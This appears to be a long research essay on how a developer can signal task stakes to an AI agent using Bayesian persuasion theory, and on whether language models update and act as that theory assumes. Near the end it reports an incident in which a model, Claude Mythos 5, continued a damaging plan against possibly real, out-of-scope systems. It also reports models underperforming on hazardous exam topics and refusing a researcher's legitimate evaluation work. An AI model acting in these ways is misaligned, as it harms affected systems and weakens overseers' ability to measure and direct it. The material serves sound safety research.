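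The policy also prevents the developer from running some safety tests. Researchers could learn a lot from experiments in which a model believes that its developer is offering it a deal. Finnveden accepts that a company may have to choose, for each model, between testing it on every plausible input and being able to communicate with it credibly, but thinks few models will need both.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is broader and less definite. The company lists several obligations to Claude, including to "Tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation." It says it cares about being honest with Claude but is still working out how to balance this against testing Claude in artificial scenarios. At the least, it hopes to "help Claude trust us when it counts".

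This leaves Anthropic to decide what Claude needs to know, and a broad warning could be enough. Claude also has no way to tell when it counts, and an honesty string would provide one. The constitution does reduce the need for trust in one respect. It asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. An agent that fully followed this advice would not need to believe its developer about which tasks are tests, though it would still have to rely on the developer to know the stakes.

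### Whether pooling is honest

The warning "The stakes are at least 0.6" is true of every task that carries it. Economists distinguish withholding information from lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models in which people can withhold information but not lie from cheap-talk models, in which they can say anything. By that division, a developer that sends the same message in several states and keeps to its rule is withholding information.

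The best argument that pooling is honest is that it still works after the developer has explained it, whereas a lie works only while the agent doesn't know about it. The developer can tell the agent the cutoff, admit that it chose 0.6 to get more questions, and expect the agent to ask anyway. The agent's expectation of 0.8 is correct on average. Finnveden's standard is looser still, because it doesn't count falsehoods as deception once the developer has told the model that some of what it has heard on the subject is false, even without saying which parts.

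However, the developer knows the exact stakes and withholds them because the agent would act differently if it knew them. This leaves the agent worse off by 0.02 per task than it would be under full disclosure. People often object to being treated this way, even when everything they were told was true. Under its constitution, Claude should not manipulate the people it works for, and should influence their beliefs only by legitimate means. If Claude chose what to tell its users in order to get the decisions it preferred, many of them would call that manipulation, and it is fair to ask why a developer should be held to a lower standard.

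One answer is that the developer has authority over the agent. It could openly instruct the agent to ask about every task above 0.5, so wanting that result isn't underhanded. I find this mostly convincing for stakes and review, where the agent has a job to do and the developer sets its terms. It is weaker for facts that affect the agent's own interests, if it has any, such as whether the developer will keep a promise to it.

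Either way, the defence depends on the agent knowing the rule. Suppose the prompt says only "high-stakes task", and the agent has learned elsewhere that people use the phrase for stakes of about 0.9. The agent will overestimate the stakes on average, and the developer will have misled it without saying anything false.

### How an agent could check the rule

Publishing the rule is the easiest step. A company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment, and public promises also reach later models through their training data. Finnveden suggests that a capable model might recognise years of real discussion as too extensive and natural to fake. Zvi similarly argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that so much discussion of the constitution will end up in training data that Anthropic could not change it without future versions of Claude and other companies' models knowing.

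Training data can also contain evidence that developers have deceived models. Finnveden criticises an experiment in the "sleeper agents" research, which studied models trained to hide bad behaviour, because the researchers did not follow through on what they had told the model, even when it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal if it revealed its misalignment, and he kept the main promises. Finnveden calls this a good precedent but notes that the prompt still contained false statements about Claude's training. Forethought wants companies to leave violations of the policy in the training data, because a model has little reason to trust a company's record if the company has removed its own failures from it.

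To tell whether a developer follows its published rule, an agent needs results from many deployments. *Persuasion for the long run* models a sender who meets a series of receivers, each of whom sees some record of how accurate the sender has been. An agent that starts each session afresh is in roughly the same position as these receivers. If they see the full record, persuasion often requires punishments that lower payoffs, even when the record is perfectly accurate. If they see only coarse summary statistics, the sender can do as well as it would with full commitment. A developer might therefore publish how often it sends each warning and how serious the tasks that carried it turned out to be, without releasing every case.

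Checking how often a developer warns against how often it promised to warn requires a large sample. If a developer promised to warn on 40 percent of tasks and warns on 50 percent, the difference is about two standard errors in a sample of 100 tasks and more than six in a sample of 1,000. Warning rates also can't reveal whether the developer changed which tasks get warnings while keeping the overall rate the same, and the developer normally reports these rates itself.

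An outside auditor could also detect swaps by comparing each message with the developer's own rating of the task. Forethought's draft gives the work to a compliance officer inside the company, who would review the logs and publish quarterly reports, and it protects whistleblowers. It also suggests that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations. An independent auditor would be more convincing, particularly if the developer had to register its rule before deployment, as medical researchers register trials.

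But the agent usually learns about the auditor from the developer. Forethought considers a cryptographic version of this problem, in which a company keeps its honesty tags secret and publishes a hash, a short code computed from them, so that a model can confirm that the tags it sees are real. Current models can't easily compute the hash without an external tool, and the company could fake the tool's output. The company could also fake the web pages a model finds when it browses the internet for evidence, although Finnveden thinks faking pages in response to a model's own searches would be harder than preparing false documents in advance.

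Audits must also look for mistakes. Forethought's draft forbids only intentional deception. Anthropic's prompts told models that a test environment had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. An auditor who looked only for lies would have missed this. To catch such errors, someone has to test the connection before the agent starts work.

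## Which disagreements make interval signals optimal

Interval signals are the easiest kind to audit, because an auditor only has to look up a task's rating and check that the message names the right range. Under some kinds of disagreement between developer and agent, the best interval signal is also the best signal of any kind, but under others the developer does worse by using only interval signals, occasionally much worse. Which case applies depends mainly on the shape of the value function V.

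### When V has at most one bump

In the simplest cases, V is convex and the developer does best to reveal every state, or V is concave and it does best to say nothing. Even with a convex V, a developer may not want a separate label for every level of harm. *Monotone Persuasion* (Mensch 2016) shows that if each extra message lowers the developer's payoff, the best signal in models like the quadratic one divides the states into intervals. The developer loses little by using only a few intervals. With quadratic losses and uniformly distributed stakes, five equal intervals keep 96 percent of the gain from full disclosure.

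Many disagreements produce a V that is convex in some places and concave in others. Dworczak and Martini showed that if the state is continuous and V is what they call affine-closed, some interval signal is the best of all signals. Roughly, V is affine-closed if a ruler laid on top of its graph can never rest on two separate bumps with a gap underneath. Kolotilin and colleagues point out in *On Monotone Persuasion* that V is affine-closed if it has no M-shaped stretch, meaning one that is concave, then convex, then concave again. An S-shaped V has only one bump, which is why upper censorship was optimal in the earlier examples.

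With one bump, the developer wants to gather states around a single favourable expectation, which one pool can do. If there are two bumps, it wants to replace a middling expectation with a mixture of two better ones. It must form both from the same range of states, and splitting that range at a single point often gives at least one side the wrong average. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2023), in *The Persuasion Duality*, note that when the state is a single number, affine-closure is necessary as well as sufficient. If V is not affine-closed, no interval signal is optimal for some prior.

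### When the agent has two options

If the agent can only ask or proceed, the developer doesn't need to draw V. Mensch proves that a monotone signal is optimal if higher stakes make asking more valuable, relative to proceeding, for both the developer and the agent. The same property made the developer's warnings credible to an agent that could check only their frequency.

The proof works by swapping messages between tasks. Suppose a signal warns the agent about a task with stakes of 0.65 but not about one with stakes of 0.9, and the developer swaps the two messages. The tasks with warnings are now more serious on average, so the agent still asks about them. The other tasks are less serious on average, so the agent still proceeds with them. The developer loses a question at 0.65 and gains one at 0.9, where it values a question more. It can repeat this until every task with a warning is more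 serious than every task without one.

Mensch's definition of a monotone signal allows the developer to split one borderline state at random between two messages, as the prosecutor does with innocent defendants. When the state is continuous, no single state has enough probability to need splitting, so a monotone signal is an interval signal.

When the agent has a third option, a swap can change what it does. The school in the earlier example gave an A to its best and worst students, and its students had three possible outcomes. If the school swapped the grades of a student averaging 1 and a student averaging 77, the B group's average would fall below 40, and the lesser company would stop hiring B students.

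The argument also fails if questions become less valuable to the developer as the stakes rise. Suppose the developer wants questions as training data, but customers mind delays more on serious tasks, so a question is worth (1 − ω)² to the developer. The agent asks when it expects stakes of at least 0.8. The best interval signal warns the agent about every task with stakes above 0.6, which gives the developer an average of 0.021 per task. A warning that covers stakes above 0.75 and below 0.023 gives it 0.028. Questions about trivial tasks are worth so much more that the developer gains by leaving some serious tasks out of the warning, which lets it include trivial ones while keeping the expected stakes at 0.8 or above.

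### Two targets that no interval signal can hit

The simplest case where interval signals fail is artificial but easy to check. Let ω be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the developer's gain depends only on the agent's posterior mean m. It gains 1 when m is exactly 0.4 or 0.6, and nothing otherwise. If the developer sends one message for all states from 0.15 to 0.65, their average is 0.4. The remaining states average 0.6, so by sending a second message for all of them, the developer gains 1 in every state.

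No interval signal succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. Under a uniform prior, an interval produces an expectation of 0.4 only if it is centred on 0.4, and the longest such interval runs from 0 to 0.8. The longest one centred on 0.6 runs from 0.2 to 1. The developer can't use both because they overlap. Shorter intervals centred on 0.4 and 0.6 avoid overlapping only if their lengths add up to 0.4 or less, so together they succeed at most 40 percent of the time.

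The developer's loss depends on how far apart the targets are. The table's middle row is an example from Chen and colleagues, and its bottom row follows a construction in *No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026).

| Targets for m | Best signal of any kind | Best interval signal, two messages | Best interval signal, any number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
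| 1/3 and 2/3 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.26 and 0.74 | 100% | 52% | 96% |

In the bottom row, the interval from 0 to 0.52 is centred on the first target and the interval from 0.52 to 0.96 on the second. A developer with three messages can use both intervals and send the third message for the last 4 percent of states. A developer with only two messages has to choose one target.

Economists use the term "bi-pooling" for a signal that sends at most two messages within each interval. With targets of 0.4 and 0.6, the whole scale is one interval. The developer could also hit both targets by sending the higher message with probability 0.2 + 0.6ω. More serious tasks would then be more likely to get the higher message, but the same task could get either one. To succeed every time, the developer must either randomize or send the messages out of order.

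Bi-pooling can also apply to only part of the scale. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), the best rule gives the bottom eighth of the scale its own message and uses two messages for the rest. One covers the states from 11/64 to 53/64. The other covers the states between 1/8 and 11/64 and those above 53/64.

### When agents fall into two groups

V can have two bumps even when the developer's preferences are ordinary. Suppose half of its agents ask when they expect stakes of 0.3 or more, the other half ask only at 0.7 or more, and the developer values every question at 1. If it reveals everything or nothing, agents ask on half of all tasks. Suppose it instead sends one message for states from 0.05 to 0.55 and another for all other states. The first message makes agents expect stakes of 0.3, so only the cautious half asks. The second makes them expect 0.7, so they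 all ask. Overall, agents ask on 75 percent of tasks. No signal does better, because the straight line that touches V at 0.3 and 0.7 lies on or above it everywhere else, as the price-function test requires.

With the best interval signal, agents ask 70 percent of the time. It needs only one automatic check, which reports whether the stakes exceed 0.6. Below 0.6 the agents expect stakes of 0.3 and half of them ask, and above it they all do. Adding a second check at 0.1 would make the messages more precise but lower the rate to 65 percent, because the cautious agents would stop asking about the most trivial tasks.

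Kolotilin and colleagues prove that if the state is continuous and V is M-shaped, the best interval signal is interval disclosure, a single cutoff, or silence. Interval disclosure reveals the exact state in a middle range and pools the states at each end. V is convex in the middle, which favours revealing, and concave at both ends, which favours pooling. As extreme states become more likely compared with moderate ones, the best interval signal changes from interval disclosure to a cutoff and then to silence. If the best interval signal reveals a middle range, no other signal beats it, but bi-pooling may beat a cutoff or silence.

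One application is to a government that censors the news in a polarised country. The government either bans every outlet or permits a single moderate one. It bans even the outlets that almost always support it, because their rare criticism would lose it its own supporters. The extra check at 0.1 backfires for the same reason.

### When ratings come in a few levels

Developers usually rate harm in a handful of levels, and the best unrestricted signal may then be random even when V is S-shaped. It is still a form of upper censorship, but it may sometimes reveal the state at the cutoff and sometimes pool it. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a developer limited to interval signals should keep the same cutoff state and either always reveal it or always pool it.

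The loss from ruling out randomness is often tiny. With the threshold distribution G(m) = 3m² − 2m³ from the earlier example and six equally likely ratings (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the best policy reveals a rating of 0 and pools ratings of 0.4 and above. It reveals a rating of 0.2 with probability 5/9 and otherwise pools it with the higher ratings. Agents then ask on 54.2 percent of tasks. Without randomness they ask on 54.0 percent, whether the developer always reveals a rating of 0.2 or always pools it. With only two states, the loss can be much larger, as it was for the prosecutor.

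A developer can sometimes use a trivial difference between tasks instead of randomizing. Suppose stakes are either 0 or 1, and the best random policy reveals a certain share of the tasks at 0 and pools the rest with the tasks at 1. If that same share of low-stakes tasks had stakes of 0.01 instead of 0, the developer could reveal all the tasks at 0.01 and pool those at 0 with those at 1. Kolotilin and colleagues use a similar example to show that the best non-random signal may pool the two extremes and reveal a state between them, even when V is S-shaped.

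### When the agent is wrong about only some tasks

So far the agent has had a threshold or, in the quadratic model, an ideal action that is a linear function of the state. A real agent may agree with the developer about most kinds of tasks and be badly wrong about one. Rehák and Senkov (2021), in *Form of Preference Misalignment Linked to State-Pooling Structure in Bayesian Persuasion*, allow any pattern of disagreement. They keep the squared losses, let ω be the developer's ideal action in each of finitely many states, and let the agent's ideal action in each state be any number.

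They start with pairs of states. Let the developer's ideal actions in two states differ by D and the agent's by sD, where s is negative if the agent's ideal moves in the opposite direction. If the agent gives the second state a probability of p, its best response is the average of its two ideals, weighted by p. Working out the developer's expected payoff gives a part that is linear in p plus the term

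s(2 − s)D²p².

V is therefore convex in p if s is between 0 and 2, and concave if s is negative or above 2. So the developer should separate the two states if the agent's ideal moves in the same direction as the developer's and by less than twice as much. It should pool them if s is negative or above 2, and the choice makes no difference if s is exactly 0 or 2. This is the slope result from the quadratic model applied to one pair of states at a time.

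For more than two states, Rehák and Senkov draw a graph with a dot for each state and connect every pair that fails the test. The developer should always reveal a state that has no connections. Two unconnected states never share a message in the best signal. Three or more states can share a message only if every pair is connected and the agent's ideal, plotted against the developer's, forms a single straight line across the group. If the plot bends, the developer gains by telling the agent more, and the procedure moves on to smaller groups.

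Suppose an agent handles three equally common kinds of tasks. The developer wants it to spend one hour checking routine tasks, two hours checking intermediate ones and three hours checking critical ones. The agent agrees about routine and critical tasks but would spend no time checking intermediate ones. The value of s is −1 between routine and intermediate tasks, 3 between intermediate and critical tasks, and 1 between routine and critical tasks. The graph therefore has lines from intermediate tasks to each of the other two kinds, but no line between routine and critical tasks.

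| Policy | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|
| Reveal the kind of every task | 1.33 |
| Reveal nothing | 1.11 |
| Reveal routine tasks, pool the other two kinds | 0.83 |
| Reveal critical tasks, pool the other two kinds | 0.83 |
| Pool half the intermediate tasks with routine ones and half with critical ones | 0.67 |

The last policy is the best of all. It uses two messages, "routine or intermediate" and "intermediate or critical", and picks one at random for each intermediate task. The agent does 40 minutes of checking after the first and two hours after the second, so every intermediate task gets some attention. The best interval signals have a 25 percent higher loss. The developer and the agent agree exactly about routine and critical tasks, but under the best policy the developer never tells the agent for certain that a task is either one. Doing so would leave fewer of these tasks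 to pool with the intermediate ones, which the agent handles badly.

Rehák and Senkov work out almost completely which policies are best when there are three states. An interval signal is optimal if all three pairs pass the test, if the only pair that fails is a pair of neighbours, or if the agent's ideals lie on one straight line whose slope is outside the range from 0 to 2. In the other cases, apart from borderline ties, the best signal splits one state between two messages. It never gives the middle state its own message while pooling the two outer ones. The slope between the outer states is a weighted average of the two inner slopes, so if the middle state passes the test with both its neighbours, the outer states pass with each other.

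With more states, the graph may leave several candidates for the best signal, and the choice between them can depend on the prior. In Rehák and Senkov's five-state example, the best signal reveals the first state and pools the second, third and fourth. It pools the fifth state with the third, with the fourth, or with each of them at different times. The graph doesn't show which.

### Pairs of states

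Beyond the posterior-mean case, the best signals can look even less like intervals. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025) consider a sender who always wants a higher action and a receiver who wants a higher action in higher states. They prove that the sender never needs a message that covers more than two states.

The earlier warning for all stakes above 0.6 shows why. It leads the agent to expect 0.8. The developer could replace it with many narrower messages, such as "either 0.7 or 0.9", each pairing a state below 0.8 with one equally far above it. The agent would still expect 0.8 and act as before. Any message in their model can be split into pairs in a similar way, because the receiver's best action depends on a single balance between states that call for a higher action and states that call for a lower one. The developer gains nothing from the finer messages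 when only the posterior mean matters, so it can merge them again. If other features of the state matter too, it may gain by using different pairs to induce different actions. Kolotilin and colleagues identify a condition under which every optimal signal consists only of pairs and single states.

The best pairs may join states at opposite extremes. In one example, from work by Goldstein and Leitner, a regulator designs stress tests to help weak banks get funding. It gives the weakest banks it wants to save the same result as the strongest, then pairs slightly less weak banks with slightly less strong ones, and so on towards the middle. The weakest and strongest banks get the most funding. In other cases, the moderate pairs produce the highest actions. The policy at the far end of the range pairs every state except one in the middle, which it reveals.

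### What a developer gives up by keeping to intervals

Besides being hard to defend, a message that joins opposite extremes can create perverse incentives. In the example with two groups of agents, only cautious agents act on the message for a task with stakes of 0.1. If a team made the task safer, lowering its stakes to 0.04, every agent would start asking about it. Similarly, at the school that gives its worst students an A, a student with an average of 5 would benefit from failing another exam.

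Random messages are hard to audit. If a developer promises to reveal a rating of 0.2 five times in nine, an auditor needs hundreds of cases to distinguish that from revealing it half the time, and even then can't say that any particular message was wrong. Under an interval rule, a single misplaced message is enough to show a breach. *On Monotone Persuasion* gives a similar example of a bank regulator that may be unable to randomise its stress-test scores in a way outsiders can verify.

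Some evidence also suggests that people use coarse information better. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Hoong and Dreyfuss on AI-assisted decisions, in which participants such as loan specialists did better with a few categories than with a more informative continuous score. The participants were human, so the result may not carry over to AI agents.

The developer has to weigh these advantages against the loss in payoff. Chen and colleagues' guarantee that intervals keep at least half of the payoff applies only if payoffs are never negative. In July 2026, Bacchiocchi and colleagues showed that when the prior is uniform, the guarantee rises to two-thirds with three or more messages but stays at one-half with two, and that neither figure can be improved.

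For two messages, they argue as follows. Suppose an unrestricted signal produces expectations of 0.4 and 0.6. Any share q of the states must average at least q/2, so a message that produces 0.4 can cover at most 80 percent of them. The interval from 0 to 0.8 also produces 0.4 and covers the full 80 percent. One cut can therefore give the developer at least as much as the first message does, and a different cut can do the same for the second. The more valuable message provides at least half the total payoff, so the better cut does too.

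The loss comes near these limits only when the developer gains from just a few narrowly defined expectations. If V is convex, concave or S-shaped and the state is continuous, there is no loss, even when the developer can send only a few messages. The developer with two groups of agents loses 7 percent, and the school loses even less. When the loss is that small, a rule that anyone can read and check is usually the better choice.

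The case for intervals is weaker when an agent neglects one particular kind of task, as in the example with the intermediate tasks. There the developer could keep the better policy but replace the coin with a recorded fact, such as whether a task's serial number is odd or even, so that an auditor could check every message. The agent must not see the serial number, though, or it could often work out which kind of task it has.

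Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best interval signal is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. For a broad class of payoffs, they also give a fast method that always achieves at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted signal. A developer with ten harm levels can try every possibility, since there are only 512 ways to divide ten ordered levels into consecutive groups.

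The guarantee gets worse when one message covers several facts. If the state consists of k numbers, the developer can divide the possible combinations into convex regions, which have no dents or holes. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can then be sure of only 1/(k + 1) of the unrestricted optimum, which is one-third for a message based on both the stakes and the chance of review. If the developer uses only rectangular regions, such as "stakes above 0.6 and chance of review below 0.2", the guarantee shrinks exponentially as the number of facts grows.

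## Whether language models respond to signals as the theory assumes

Every payoff calculated so far depends on the agent behaving like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. It has to update its beliefs roughly by Bayes's rule, act on stable preferences given those beliefs, and take the developer's message to mean what the developer says it means. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models often came fairly close to Bayes's rule, though their errors were large enough to change the best signal. They were less reliable at acting on their beliefs, and they often doubted statements about whether a situation was real.

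### How closely models follow Bayes's rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, studied models that had learned only to predict text. They measured, for example, how likely a model was to name Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author, and the probability it gave to each author's admirer preferring "social observers". Bayes's rule then determines how far that preference should shift the odds between the two authors. Across 6,460 comparisons, the actual shifts correlated with the correct ones at between 0.48 and 0.74, and larger models generally did better. But every model's shifts were too small, at only 30 to 48 percent of the correct size on a logarithmic scale.

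An agent like this follows the rule

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^β,

with β at about 0.4 instead of 1. In the courtroom example, the result g should multiply the odds of guilt by 7/3, but with β = 0.4 it multiplies them by only 1.4. The judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.38, and she acquits everyone. The prosecutor can win her back by letting only 12 percent of innocent defendants produce g, instead of 43 percent. He then gets convictions in 38 percent of cases instead of 60.

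The largest of these models had about 15 billion parameters, and none had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Assistants seem to do better on simple problems. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, though the differences were statistically significant.

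Bigger models can also overreact to evidence. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight assistants up to 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked for the chance that the next would be heads. After 75 heads in 100 flips, someone who began with no idea of the bias should say 0.745. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. When judging how urgent a patient's symptoms were, the models tended to rate cases of middling urgency too close to the extremes. An agent with that tendency would gain little from a carefully graded scale of harm.

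The size of a model's updates also depends on when the evidence arrives and whether it agrees with the model's existing answer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at the start of a series of repeated games but became too small as play went on. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's response to advice with that of an ideal observer. Advice that contradicted the model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and advice that agreed with it 1.10 times as much. A developer that measures an agent's updates only once, at the start of a short task, could easily get the wrong figure for a long one.

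In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models act as the judge in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with the evidence split into three rounds. Where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers could estimate the correct posterior, and the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with it. But the models convicted more often when the evidence for guilt came first, even when the researchers had told them to follow Bayes's rule, which makes order irrelevant once all the evidence is in.

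The same experiments suggest that a developer can partly choose how its agent updates. After the first round of evidence in the prosecution's preferred order, GPT-5 convicted 87 percent of the time when told to follow Bayes's rule, but 26 percent when told to pull its belief back towards a fixed reference point. Smaller models followed such instructions poorly, but rewarding one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, for matching a specified rule cut its average error from 0.24 to 0.18 on rules with more extreme settings than those it had trained on.

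Working out what a signal implies takes some reasoning as well as arithmetic. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gave five models 62 persuasion problems with known theoretical answers. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, came close enough to those answers to be used in further experiments. Models also respond to messages nobody has explained to them. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models playing games with one another based their choices partly on numbers other models sent, but not on random numbers presented in the same way.

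### What slow updating does to a warning

In the ask-first example where the agent's threshold is 0.8, the developer's best policy was to give the same warning for all tasks with stakes above 0.6. Suppose the agent moves only a share λ of the way from its prior expectation of 0.5 to the correct one (a λ above 1 would mean that it overreacts). For the agent to reach 0.8, the stakes of the warned tasks must average 0.5 + 0.3/λ, so the developer has to set the cutoff at 0.6/λ, which is higher than before if λ is below 1.

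| How far the agent moves | Best cutoff | Developer's payoff, one warning | Developer's payoff, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.055 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.061 | 0.033 |
| 50% | None works | 0 | 0 |

An agent that moves its estimate only half way toward what it is told expects stakes of 0.75 when the developer says they are 1, so no single message can make it ask. An agent that overreacts by a fifth asks about exactly the tasks the developer wants it to ask about.

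How an agent under-reacts therefore matters as well as how much. The judge with β = 0.4 needs stronger evidence than a Bayesian, but conclusive evidence still convinces her completely, whereas no single message can completely convince the agent that always stops half way. Imran and colleagues measured the judge's kind of under-reaction, so their figures of 30 to 48 percent should not be read as values of λ.

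A developer can exceed the ceiling by repeating a message. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, call the agent that moves part of the way a conservative Bayesian. A true Bayesian learns nothing from hearing a message again, but a conservative one moves part of the remaining distance each time. If the developer tells the half-way agent that the stakes are above 0.8, its expectation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, since those tasks average 0.9. Repeating the message raises the expectation to 0.8, so the agent asks and the developer's payoff is 0.08. If the developer instead warns of stakes above about 0.69 and sends the warning three times, the payoff is 0.108.

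Azrieli and Das prove that a sender can always gain from a sequence of messages when the receiver is a conservative Bayesian with two actions and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. The courtroom example meets these conditions. Repetition also helps the prosecutor there because a conservative judge never rules anything out. Even after a result that points to innocence, she gives guilt some probability, so the prosecutor can order another test. The sender also gains from a sequence of messages when the two sides' ideal actions differ by a constant amount, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

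*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) distinguishes two departures from Bayes's rule, distorting the prior and distorting the strength of the evidence. In its persuasion model, distorting the prior has no qualitative effect on the sender's best signal, but distorting the evidence can drastically change which states the sender should reveal, depending on whether the receiver's distortion function is concave or convex. A developer would therefore learn more from testing how a model responds to weak and strong evidence than from testing whether it neglects base rates.

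### From belief to action

A signal can work through beliefs only if beliefs predict what the agent does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes this testable. If a model acts as though it has a belief about a case, a single number for that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many different questions about the case, whereas no such number exists if its behaviour is incoherent.

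There is some evidence that language models have coherent preferences. Imran and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models were more decisive and broke transitivity less often. (Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) But a model can rank outcomes consistently and still change its threshold for asking from one hour to the next, and the calculations in the ask-first example depend on that threshold staying constant.

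The step from belief to action looks weaker. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could often state accurately how uncertain they were, but they didn't use those estimates to reduce their losses, even when errors carried severe penalties. Similarly, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that agents in simple grid worlds often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted reasoning.

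Statements about what is at stake may also have less effect than the theory suggests. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent open-weight models on tasks such as completing tax and medical records from given facts. Showing the models that their options had different consequences raised the rate of distorted records in 8 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 7. Adding a sentence that linked the outcome to the interests of the model's role, or of the party it represented, lowered the average rate slightly, from 36.7 to 32.5 percent. Replacing the filing rule with an internal one that conflicted with the facts raised the rate from 1.2 to 24.8 percent. These results suggest that instructions can change a model's behavior much more than information can. They don't show that warnings about harm would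 fail, because the stakes described did not include the harm a mistake would do to someone else.

The clearest evidence of a gap between belief and action is in Anthropic's September assessment of its incidents. When researchers added evidence of a real environment just before Claude Mythos 5 committed to its most damaging plan, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It continued with the plan in about 45 percent of re-runs, with or without the added evidence. If an agent acts the same whatever it believes about a fact, V is linear in that belief, and the developer gains nothing by choosing what to reveal about it.

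A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop Mythos 5, but in 22 percent of runs the model went looking for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, 55 percent after one turn of the model's own activity, and 40 percent after three. If a warning about stakes lost its effect at that rate, sending it three turns before the agent's decision instead of immediately before would cut the developer's payoff in the ask-first example by more than half.

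The unreleased research model in the same assessment seems to have relied heavily on its own written reasoning. Normally it backed off in 5.5 percent of re-runs. It always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement said it was simulated. Like Okcu and colleagues' result, this suggests that a fact reliably changes the model's action only if it appears in the model's reasoning about the decision, and that having it elsewhere in the context is often not enough.

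### Whether models believe what they are told

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to suspect, or ability to tell, that it is being tested. It matters here because a developer might want to tell a model, truthfully, that its task is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt that they were deployed, then asked whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. The models still answered "evaluation" with a probability of 15 to 55 percent.

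The wording of the rest of the prompt also affected the answer. Baek and colleagues added paragraphs in the style of either an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, or an ordinary user. The researcher's style raised the probability of answering "evaluation" by 13 to 27 percent (probably percentage points, since the measure is itself a probability). When the prompt said that they were helping a real user, versions of three models that reason before answering detected an evaluation 9 to 31 points more often than versions that don't. The question itself may have suggested the possibility of a test, so these figures could overstate how suspicious the models are in ordinary use.

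Even the lowest figure would make warnings much less useful. Suppose the agent in the ask-first example thinks there is a 15 percent chance that any warning comes from a test with nothing at stake. The developer can then warn only when the stakes are above 0.88, and its payoff falls from 0.12 to 0.052. Because the loss comes from the agent's suspicion, a developer that has never sent a false warning loses as much as one that has, if their agents are equally suspicious.

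The UK AI Security Institute found that how suspicious models are depends heavily on the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used records of institute staff working with a coding assistant to recreate the same kinds of tasks in a simulated environment. When asked to pick out the simulation, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But the models could easily tell ordinary use from scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often on the grounds that these scenarios were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

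Warning an agent about high stakes may make it suspect a test, so the messages that matter most could be the ones it finds hardest to believe. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being asked in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. Many of these models then carried on as if the scenario were real, so raising the possibility does not establish that a model believed it was being tested.

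Models may even object to the deception. A researcher at the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would report that they were deployed. It first refused, saying it was concerned about tricking models about their situation, and agreed only after the researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important. The preview of Opus 4.5 refused even with the document.

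Telling models that they are being evaluated has had only small effects. When Qi and colleagues did so, the average rate of distorted records fell from 32.4 to 25.4 percent, though most of the reductions varied when the researchers repeated the runs. The models also used a forbidden tool somewhat less often when the permitted one had permanently failed. On exam questions, six of the seven models lost 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous topics relative to harmless ones. This loss is a mild form of deliberate underperformance, which would mislead anyone measuring what a model can do, even though all three shifts initially look safer.

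The effect may be small because the models already suspected a test and so learned little from the announcement. Qi and colleagues also tried a notice that someone might check the record, which resembles a message about how closely people will review the agent's work. The notice had no consistent effect, though distortion was already rare in that version of the task.

### Models that kept believing they were in a simulation

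The incidents at Anthropic show the opposite problem, in which models stuck to a false statement after the evidence weighed against it. In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they thought the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

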